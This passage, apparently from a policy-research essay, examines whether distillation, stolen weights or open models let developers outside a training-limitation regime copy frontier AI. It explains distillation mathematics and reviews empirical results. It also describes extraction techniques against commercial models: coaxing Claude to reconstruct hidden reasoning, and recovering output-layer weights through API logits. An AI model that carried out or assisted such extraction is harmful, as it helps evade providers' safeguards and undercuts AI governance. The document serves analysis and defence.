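# Distillation, weight theft and open models as ways for excluded developers to reach the AI frontier

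## Why limits on training may not limit who has a frontier model

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given time, takes thousands of specialised chips, months of running time and, at the leading companies, billions of dollars a year in research. Several proposals for governing AI depend on that expense. If few organisations can build a frontier model, governments could confine the work to one project or a few supervised ones, and monitor the chips to make sure nobody else attempts it. But a finished model is a set of files, which is far easier to move than the equipment that produced it, and anyone with permission to use the model can record what it writes. Limits on who may train a model therefore do not by themselves control who can copy it.

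Developers can copy models in three ways. They can train their own model on the outputs of a leading one, which researchers call distillation. American companies have accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing this without permission. Developers can also steal a leading model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and then run or alter the model at will. Finally, they can build on an open-weight model, whose weights a company has published for anyone to download, instead of starting from scratch.

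### Proposals to confine training

A consolidation regime would limit frontier training to one project or a few supervised ones. None exists yet. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage described a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which many countries and companies would pool their resources in a single civilian development effort, possibly spread over several sites.

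Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note presented as work in progress, sets out a more detailed plan based on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that ran early communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands and Japan. Members would need the project's approval and oversight to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Non-members that gave up frontier training would get a share of the equity and cheap, restricted access to the project's models. Non-members that continued frontier training would lose all AI-related trade.

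The project Forethought describes would, if the technology allows, encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founding members, partly so that outside states could not steal them and build something more advanced and less safe. But the project would also let well-behaved outsiders query models of its choosing, and they could distill those models without stealing the weights, because distillation requires only a model's replies.

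Other proposals would stop frontier training altogether. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP upwards. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists a separate ban on post-training, the later stages of making a model, above 10²³ FLOP. A halt is not strictly a consolidation regime, but it has the same enforcement problem, because existing models would stay in use and somebody would have to keep outsiders from copying and improving them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has asked for something looser, an international body to oversee the labs,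 modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency (SiliconANGLE, July 2026).

Copying is a problem for regimes whose benefits depend on a few developers staying ahead of everyone else. Some plans intend wide access. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that is also a recommendation, the world delays superintelligence until 2040 but makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier.

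### Who would be left outside

An excluded developer is any company, state or group outside a regime that limits training. Scher and colleagues distinguish members who cheat in secret, states that never join and rogue actors. The means available to outsiders differ greatly.

Companies in a rival state can openly raise money on a stock exchange, recruit, rent data centres and, unless somebody stops them, buy access to foreign models like any other customer. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They are still poor compared with the leading developers. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the two combined.

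A covert state programme has a government's money and intelligence services, so it is the most likely to steal weights, but it has to stay hidden. Scher and colleagues propose that the coalition track chips through the supply chain, look for unexplained power consumption, carry out challenge inspections, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to ban, so a team's disappearance might be noticed. Copying a model saves such a programme money and also makes it easier to hide, because the training run is smaller.

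An illegal private group would have the fewest chips. The MIRI draft would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a common unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.19 million H100-equivalents for Anthropic at the end of 2025, about 74,000 times the draft's limit.

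Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together were probably using less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest presumably belongs to cloud companies and other firms in countries that would join a regime, so outsiders probably could not use it freely, though the regime would have to police it.

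### What training involves

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what the function does, and the biggest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. The function's input and output are text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Pre-training is the first stage of training and usually the longest. The model predicts the next token in a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and slightly adjusts every weight to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model has broad knowledge and can continue a text fluently, but it is a poor assistant.

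The rest of training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked examples, such as a question with a good answer. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Programming suits this well because automatic tests can check the result. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference.

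A rule of thumb gives the computing that training needs:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Producing a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. Inference needs only the first two. For models that use just a fraction of their weights for any one token, only the active parameters count. The rule fits pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, but it fits reinforcement learning less well because much of the work there is generating attempts.

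Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nine times the MIRI ceiling. As of mid-2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so if the trend held, the largest runs of 2026 have already passed Forethought's line of 10²⁷ FLOP, whether or not anyone has published the figure.

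A compute threshold that catches original training can miss distillation completely. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, a model that DeepSeek released in 2025. Training a student model of 32 billion parameters on that much text once takes around 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. Sixteen H100s running at a quarter of their peak speed would finish in a little over two days. The same chips would need about eight years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and some 4,000 years to match the training compute of Grok 4. The distillation estimate excludes the student's pre-training, which somebody has already paid for, and it doesn't show how good the copy is.

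### What a frontier developer pays for

The final training run for a released model is only part of what a developer spends. Before that run, developers experiment at smaller scales to find out which ideas work, and train whole models that they never release. They have to collect, clean and increasingly generate data. Reinforcement learning needs large numbers of practice tasks that can be scored reliably. Developers also pay for salaries and for the inference that serves customers.

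Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three companies. It calls the figures for Anthropic somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports. The figures for the other two companies come from stock-market filings.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research and development compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
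| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff and everything else | 30% | 43% | 38% |

Spending by the leading developers has grown quickly since. Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing reports $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of it went on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). *AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists OpenAI's reported cloud bill as $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and the company has committed about $50 billion for 2026.

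Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research compute spending that goes into final training runs at the three companies for which they could find data. They matched each company's research compute spending over a year to the models it released about a quarter later. They then converted the estimated training FLOP of those models into dollars, using the speed of the chips, the share of that speed that training achieves, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

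Final runs took 9.6% of about $5 billion in spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax. The MiniMax share is uncertain because a large part of it is one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could place only between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs may account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

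If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a follower who already knows what works could in principle skip most of the cost, even before saving anything on the final run. Followers can get some of that knowledge without copying models, through publications, gossip and researchers who change jobs. If followers do save this way, they should put a larger share of their research compute into final runs than leaders do. MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of large-scale distillation, fits this prediction if Hailuo counts. Z.ai does not clearly fit it. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies, which seems right. Still, both followers spent more than three-quarters of their research compute on something other than final runs, so whatever they learned from the leaders had not removed their need to experiment. Comparing a follower's final run with a leader's entire research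 budget will therefore exaggerate how much the follower saved.

### The argument in four premises

The case that copying would undo a consolidation regime rests on four claims:

1. Excluded developers can get at a leading model's outputs or its weights.
2. Copying carries over the capabilities that matter.
3. Copying costs far less than developing a comparable model independently.
4. The result is near enough to the frontier to defeat the regime's purpose.

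All of these claims have to hold for the same developer using the same route. Someone who steals the weights has the model itself, so the second claim holds almost automatically, but the first is hard to satisfy. A paying customer can easily get outputs, unless the leading developers keep their best models to themselves or to selected clients, but it is uncertain how much of the model's ability those outputs convey. As for compute, Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. That might be enough for a rival state's companies but useless to a group with sixteen chips.

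The fourth claim depends on the regime's purpose. Forethought wants at least a short monopoly, so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments, and considers even the ability to pause for a few months at a time hugely valuable. A copy that arrived within those few months would destroy most of the benefit. Scher and colleagues have a longer delay in mind, potentially decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the two countries paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Their agreement is meant to prevent superintelligence, so a copy of an existing model would defeat its purpose only if the copier could go on to develop more capable models.

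## How one model is trained on another's outputs

Distillation began as a way for companies to shrink their own models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted the accuracy of very large neural networks without the expense of running them for many users. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, they trained a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. The student did much better than the same network trained on the original data alone. Developers now use the word for almost any training that relies on a stronger model's outputs, and outsiders can usually manage only this looser kind.

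### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A network that sorts images computes a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for answer i and T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 1, and 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at temperature 2. The order stays the same, but the first answer falls from 7.4 times as probable as the third to 2.7 times. Doubling the temperature replaces every such ratio with its square root.

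The softer probabilities make it easier for the student to learn from the answers the teacher rates as unlikely. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a good network gives a very small chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being a carrot. The label "BMW" alone doesn't contain this information. Suppose the teacher gives a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. Probabilities that small hardly affect training at temperature 1, but at temperature 20 the 3 becomes half as probable as the 2 and the 7 a little over a third as probable, so the student can learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7.

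The student usually trains on the teacher's probabilities and the correct answers together:

loss = (1 − α) × T² × H(teacher at T, student at T) + α × H(correct answer, student at 1)

H(p, q) is the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ. For a given target p, it is smallest when q matches p. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a fairly small α, which put most of the weight on the teacher. The T² offsets the effect of a higher temperature, which shrinks the corrections from the teacher's probabilities by roughly that factor.

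Suppose the first of the three answers above is correct and the student gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, swapping the teacher's last two. The second term of the loss is the same as if the student had copied the teacher perfectly, because the correct answer still gets 0.67. But the cross-entropy with the teacher, at temperature 1, is 0.99 instead of 0.83, so training will push the student to fix the mistake.

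Hinton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 when trained normally and 74 when it also had to match the large network's outputs at temperature 20. They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After they corrected the small network's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set without having seen one in training. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network assigned to images of other digits.

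### Why outsiders train on text instead

A language model's output at each step is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, adapted distillation to such models using machine translation. In their word-level method, the student matches the teacher's probabilities at every position in an existing text. They also wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for whole translations, but there are far too many possible translations to add up. So they had the teacher write one highly probable translation and trained the student on it as though it were the correct one:

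−Σᵤ q(u | s) log p(u | s) ≈ −log p(û | s)

In this formula, s is the source sentence, u ranges over every possible translation, û is the one the teacher produced, and q and p are the teacher's and student's probabilities. The approximation is crude, because a single translation accounted for only about 1.3% of the teacher's total probability in the German and English experiments. It still worked, and it beat word-level distillation on English to German.

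The right-hand side is also the loss that supervised fine-tuning minimises. Lambert explains in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training that sequence-level distillation is supervised fine-tuning on text that the teacher generated. This is what people mean when they say that Chinese models distil GPT or Claude.

An outside customer reaches a commercial model through an API (application programming interface), which takes in text and returns text. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now reveal, at most, the probability of the token the model produced at each step. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter Interconnects, concludes that the strict form of distillation is impossible through such an API.

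A developer who has the teacher's weights gets far more information from it. In *LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) distilled Apertus, an open model with 8 billion parameters, into three smaller models. For each of 1.7 trillion tokens of text, they computed the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary and stored the 256 highest. The stored data filled about 1.5 petabytes of disk even after compression.

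Customers can recover a little of this by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. That would show the common alternatives, but seeing a one-in-a-million token even once would take about a million requests. Per-token matching also requires both models to split text into the same tokens. Lambert notes that this is one reason the technique works best within one company's family of models.

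### What a developer can get from a teacher

Outsiders can use a teacher for much more than example answers. The uses differ in the access they need and in what they save.

| Use of the teacher | Access needed | Cost replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Matching its probabilities | Weights, or probabilities for many tokens at every step | Much of a smaller model's pre-training |
| Example answers | Text | People to write good answers |
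| Reasoning traces | Text that includes the reasoning | Part of the reinforcement learning that produced it |
| Grading | Text, continuously if grading happens during training | Human raters, or building a separate grading model |
| Writing tasks | Text and code | Experts and engineers to design exercises and tests |
| Cleaning data | Text, from almost any capable model | Human editors and the developer's own inference |
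| Correcting the student's attempts | Its probability for each token the student wrote, or written feedback | Part of reinforcement learning |

Among the well-known public datasets of model-written examples that Lambert lists, Stanford Alpaca, from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or roughly 200 tokens per example. OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 tokens per example. OpenThoughts is a reasoning dataset, and a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer, is often much longer than the answer.

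Closed providers have largely stopped showing customers these traces. Google's Gemini probably began hiding them because of fears of distillation, according to Interconnects. Developers can instead use open-weight models, whose full output is visible, or try to get a closed model to write out its reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes one such technique to DeepSeek, in which the prompt gave Claude a finished response and asked it to imagine the step-by-step reasoning behind it. This reconstructed reasoning may differ from what the model originally did, but a student model could still learn from it if the steps were sound. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body for leading AI developers, describes another technique, in which the customer submits a draft chain of reasoning and asks the model to criticise and improve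 it.

**Grading.** The automatic tests that score programs in reinforcement learning can't score an essay. One solution is a rubric, a list of criteria written for each task. In Lambert's example, the task is to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some criteria are strict, such as naming exactly five, each from a different culture, and others are softer, such as using engaging language. The teacher marks the student's answers against the rubric, so it serves as the reward model, the part of the training system that supplies scores. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs between $1 and $10 or more, and a model's judgement less than a cent. A student trained this way doesn't need to see any answers written by the teacher, and could in principle learn to write better ones than the teacher can.

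**Tasks and environments.** For reinforcement learning in programming, each exercise needs instructions, starting code and tests to check whether the student model has succeeded. A strong model can write all three. Anthropic says distillers want either high-quality responses to train on or tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning.

**Cleaning data.** Interconnects describes most distillation as fairly mundane work in which a model uses many tokens to refine existing data into a small amount of good training text. This takes a lot of computing. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 used millions of chip-hours to make synthetic data. A company that has money but can't get enough chips can in effect rent a model provider's chips by paying to use its API.

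### Correcting the student's own attempts

A student that trains only on the teacher's text doesn't learn what to do after its own mistakes. One bad token can lead it into a situation its training examples never covered, where further mistakes are more likely. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher gives feedback on it, as the answer to this mismatch.

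The mathematical argument comes from imitation learning, in which a machine learns by copying an expert's actions. If the student errs at a rate ε per step in situations the expert would meet, its accumulated error over L steps can grow as fast as εL². If the expert also corrects the student in situations the student's own actions lead to, the bound falls to the order of εL. Lambert cautions that this argument is more of an analogy for language models, because they match probabilities instead of choosing right or wrong actions.

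In the common form of on-policy distillation, each token the student writes gets a score:

score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is +1.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning may produce only one score for a whole attempt, so the student learns much less from each attempt. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes matching the results of reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks with a fraction of the compute, as Alibaba's Qwen team had done before. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, puts the fraction at roughly a tenth.

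This method is harder for outsiders to use because the teacher has to assign probabilities to text it didn't write. OpenAI's API once allowed this for text in the customer's prompt, but the company removed the option, according to Carlini, Paleka and colleagues' *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). If the teacher returns only text, developers can instead use written corrections, critiques or preferences between two attempts, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) explains. That feedback is less detailed than a probability for every token.

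In reinforcement learning, a student model must generate its own attempts even when it has a teacher, and according to Interconnects this takes most of the compute. An excluded developer who gets tasks and grades from a leading model still needs enough chips to run those attempts.

### Where distillation begins and ends

If distillation means training one model on another's outputs, those outputs should include grades and exercises as well as answers, because they also determine what the student model learns. Some cases are still hard to classify under this definition.

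A company that trains a small model on its own large one is distilling in the fullest sense, and no one disputes its right to do so. Anthropic says that frontier labs do this routinely to make cheaper versions for customers. Panferov and colleagues produced the teacher's probabilities and pre-trained all three students with less than 12% of the compute used to pre-train the teacher. Companies also train several specialist models and distil them into one, as Lambert reports of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The teacher and student can even be the same model. Cursor, the developer of the coding model Composer 2.5, had a judge find mistakes in the model's work and insert hints, then trained the model to do without the hints what it had done with them. This method can reasonably be called distillation, but it doesn't transfer any capability from one developer to another.

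A crawl of the recent web will contain plenty of text written by chatbots. Lambert's definition of synthetic data is broad enough to include all of it. But it would be odd to call training on this text distillation when the developer hasn't chosen a teacher and may not even know which model wrote what. A developer who deliberately searches the crawl for conversations with one leading model and gives them extra weight in training is distilling that model. The model's owner may object but can't stop this by closing an account, because the developer got the conversations from the web.

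Fine-tuning a small model on a few thousand of a leading model's answers is clearly distillation, and may well break the provider's terms, which commonly forbid using outputs to build competitors. The size of the dataset affects how much the small model gains, but not whether the activity counts as distillation. According to Interconnects, academics and open-model developers worried about these terms in 2022 and 2023. The worry faded later in 2024, and no provider took action against the smaller developers. In September 2026, American security agencies called distillation itself legitimate but objected to coordinated extraction, misused accounts and proxies that hide the customer, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

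The hardest case to classify is a company whose engineers use a rival's coding assistant to write their training software. The assistant speeds up the work, perhaps a great deal, and its owner may forbid this. But the new model doesn't learn from the assistant's output, so this is better described as research help than as distillation. It becomes distillation if the company saves the sessions and fine-tunes on them, or if the assistant writes the exercises and tests on which the new model practises. A provider would struggle to tell these uses apart from a single request. The Frontier Model Forum warns that every method on its list also has harmless uses, and Anthropic relies on patterns, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts.

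### Recovering weights through an API

A distilled student has its own weights, which need not resemble the teacher's. Some researchers have tried to work out a model's weights from its replies. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) discusses both this and distillation as forms of model extraction, but recovering weights has had much less success with large models.

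In 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, with the company's permission and for less than $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost a few thousand dollars. The final layer converts a list of internal numbers, 1,024 in ada and 2,048 in babbage, into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Because there are many more tokens than internal numbers, the logits are highly redundant, and anyone who collects enough of them can work out the layer, apart from a change of coordinates that the outputs don't reveal.

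One layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, the final layer has about 131 million weights (4,096 × 32,000), roughly 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version, it is 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get beyond a single layer and did not expect to steal an entire commercial model. Their method relied on a setting that let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

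Later work has found other leaks. Ellis and colleagues estimated the width (the length of that internal list) of 32 open models with an average error of 23%, using only the probability of each produced token and the time a reply took. For models above 3 billion parameters, their estimates of the number of layers and the total size had average errors of up to about 53%. The method took more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of parameters, and it revealed only the model's rough dimensions, not its weights. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered weights using only the model's choice of token. They reconstructed the 512 × 64 output layer of a small model, again up to a change of coordinates, in a setting where customers could still adjust the probabilities of individual tokens. They also found that a small change in the order of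 the arithmetic suppressed the leak.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (December 2026), Zheng, Chen and Dong went beyond the final layer and recovered a complete transformer block, the unit that language models stack dozens of times. The block had just over a million parameters, and a model of 100 billion parameters is about 100,000 times larger. It was also synthetic and isolated, so they could feed it any numbers and read the numbers that came out, whereas a commercial API accepts and returns text, with many blocks in between. Nobody has shown a way to recover a frontier model's weights through its API, so an outsider who wants them has to obtain the files.

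## What distillation transfers and where it falls short

A student model trained on a frontier model's outputs may be much weaker than its teacher. In 2023, researchers found that students mostly learned a leading model's writing style. Training on reasoning traces has since worked much better, at least in mathematics and programming.

### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

After ChatGPT's release, several groups fine-tuned small open models on its answers and reported that these models nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers, for example, put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned three open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers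 with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

But in automatic tests on exam questions, factual questions and programming problems, the students did no better than the models they started from, and training on more ChatGPT text didn't help. On one set of factual questions, the base model with 13 billion parameters answered 20% correctly, the student 15%, and ChatGPT 31%.

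The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained base model also did so 13% of the time and the student 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. Asked to compare two reinforcement learning algorithms, the best student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its account was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss this.

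Gudibande and colleagues argued that the student models could not acquire knowledge their base models lacked, because they were trained on far too little text, perhaps a thousandth of what pre-training uses. Fine-tuning mainly trained them to express knowledge already in the base models. Starting from a larger base model raised scores much more than adding imitation data did.

A narrower experiment in the same paper went better. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers resembling those in the factual test. Training on these raised the larger student's score from 20% to 27%, closing almost two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. So even in 2023, a developer could copy a chosen skill fairly well by collecting examples of it, although broad imitation using ordinary chat failed. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged that they had tried only supervised fine-tuning, and that using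 ChatGPT to grade a student during reinforcement learning might have worked better.

### What reasoning traces changed

Reasoning traces include wrong turns and corrections, so they give a student more to imitate than tone and layout.

DeepSeek published a direct test in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper introducing its reasoning model R1. The company trained Qwen2.5-32B, Alibaba's open model with 32 billion parameters, in two ways. One version went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The other had only supervised fine-tuning, on about 800,000 samples that R1 had generated.

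| Score, % | AIME 2024 (school mathematics competition) | MATH-500 (competition problems) | GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming contests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Student after distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled model outscored the one trained with reinforcement learning on every test. It closed almost four-fifths of that model's gap to R1 on AIME but less than half of the gap on GPQA, which requires more scientific knowledge. Results were even more uneven for the smallest student, which has 1.5 billion parameters. It beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME, by 28.9% to 9.3%, but trailed it on GPQA, by 33.8% to 49.9%. The students seem to have learned how to work through a problem more readily than they learned facts.

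The comparison leaves out the cost of creating the teacher, R1, a far larger model that had been through extensive reinforcement learning of its own. It therefore doesn't show that distillation is the cheaper way to produce a new capability. But an excluded developer can use a teacher that somebody else has already trained. For such a developer, the experiment suggests that distillation can produce a better small model than repeating the reinforcement learning would.

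### Why a thousand examples can be enough

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) got a large improvement from just 1,000 examples. They gathered about 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and answer for each. They then selected 1,000, mostly by discarding questions that two Qwen models could already solve and sampling from the remainder across a wide range of subjects. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on this set took 26 minutes on 16 H100s.

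The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when the software also kept it from finishing too early by replacing its stop signal with the word "Wait". Gemini scored 60.0%. Without that intervention, training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% and took more than fifty times as much computation. AIME has only 30 problems, so 50.0% and 53.3% differ by one problem, and the extra data could still have a substantial benefit that a test this small would miss. The selection of examples did matter, since training on 1,000 picked at random gave 36.7%.

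One thousand traces of 10,000 tokens each would come to 10 million tokens, far less than the 150 million that failed to improve models trained to imitate ChatGPT. Muennighoff and colleagues think that the model already had the ability to reason, because pre-training had exposed it to large amounts of reasoning, and that fine-tuning only activated it.

A well-trained base model can already carry out the individual steps of a solution, such as rearranging an equation, recalling a theorem or noticing a contradiction, but by default it may commit to an answer too soon and never look for its own mistakes. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it will get all 20 right in about 36% of attempts. If it learns to check its work and catches half of its errors, that rises to 60%, although it has learned no new mathematics. Checking and backtracking look much the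 same from one problem to the next, so a few hundred good examples may be enough to teach the habit.

Two other results fit this explanation. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces ended in an answer that the team's automatic grader accepted, so the student can't have relied mainly on correct solutions. DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning, without any traces, to get longer, better reasoning from an older model, Qwen2-Math-7B. The company chose it because it predates the first commercial reasoning model, so its pre-training data couldn't have included such traces. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version.

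The 2023 and 2025 findings conflict less than they seem to, because both suggest that fine-tuning draws on what a model learned in pre-training. By 2025, open base models were much better, and the teachers' text showed the kind of step-by-step reasoning that could draw on what those models had learned. An excluded developer still needs a strong base model, which it has to train or get from someone else.

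Training on more than a thousand examples can also teach a student more. The student trained on 800,000 of R1's outputs scored 16 points higher on AIME than s1's best result. Teacher quality probably explains part of this gap. Muennighoff and colleagues list two other students with 32 billion parameters, each trained on 17,000 examples. The one that learned from R1 scored 63.3%, while the one that learned from QwQ, an earlier and weaker reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 43.3%.

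### A small student with commercial teachers

R1's traces are openly available. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested distillation from commercial models, whose providers show customers at most a summary of the reasoning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, an open Meta model with 3 billion parameters, on traces from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models. They used GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and MATH, a much harder collection of competition problems.

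| Student's training | GSM8K, % correct | MATH, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |

Adding the traces raised the student's score on GSM8K by about 50 points over training on questions and answers alone, but on MATH by only one to five. GSM8K's word problems take a few steps of arithmetic that a small model can probably do already, once it learns to write them down. MATH's competition problems call for techniques the model may not know, and for longer arguments in which a weak model has more chances to go wrong. This again suggests that traces help a student use its existing abilities more than they teach it new ones.

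The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, though. Oddly, the student trained on bare answers did worse on the easy problems than on the hard ones. It presumably had to produce each answer without working, and much of the gain on GSM8K may come simply from writing out the steps.

Small students can also do far better on competition mathematics than these figures imply. DeepSeek's student with 1.5 billion parameters, half the size of the Llama model, scored 83.9% on MATH-500 after training on R1's 800,000 samples. Allouah and colleagues used roughly 5,000 training problems from each collection and, in their main experiments, capped the teacher's text at about 1,000 tokens. Their open teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, solved 62% of the MATH problems under that cap, although DeepSeek had measured it at 92.8% on MATH-500. A few thousand short traces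 may have been too little training data.

That open teacher brought the Llama student to about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH, roughly the scores it reached with the commercial models. Either the student was too weak to benefit from better teachers or the summaries had removed what made them better, and the experiment can't show which. If the student was too weak, an excluded developer with a larger one would gain more from a commercial model, but if the summaries were to blame, it might not.

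### Reasoning traces or a bigger student

Training on long reasoning traces takes a lot of compute. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) asked whether a developer would do better to use the same compute on a larger student and shorter answers. Their teacher was Qwen3-235B, an open model whose reasoning they could switch on or off. They gave it the same prompts in both modes, so the two sets of training data differed only in whether they included the reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5 students of five sizes and tested them on 18 benchmarks.

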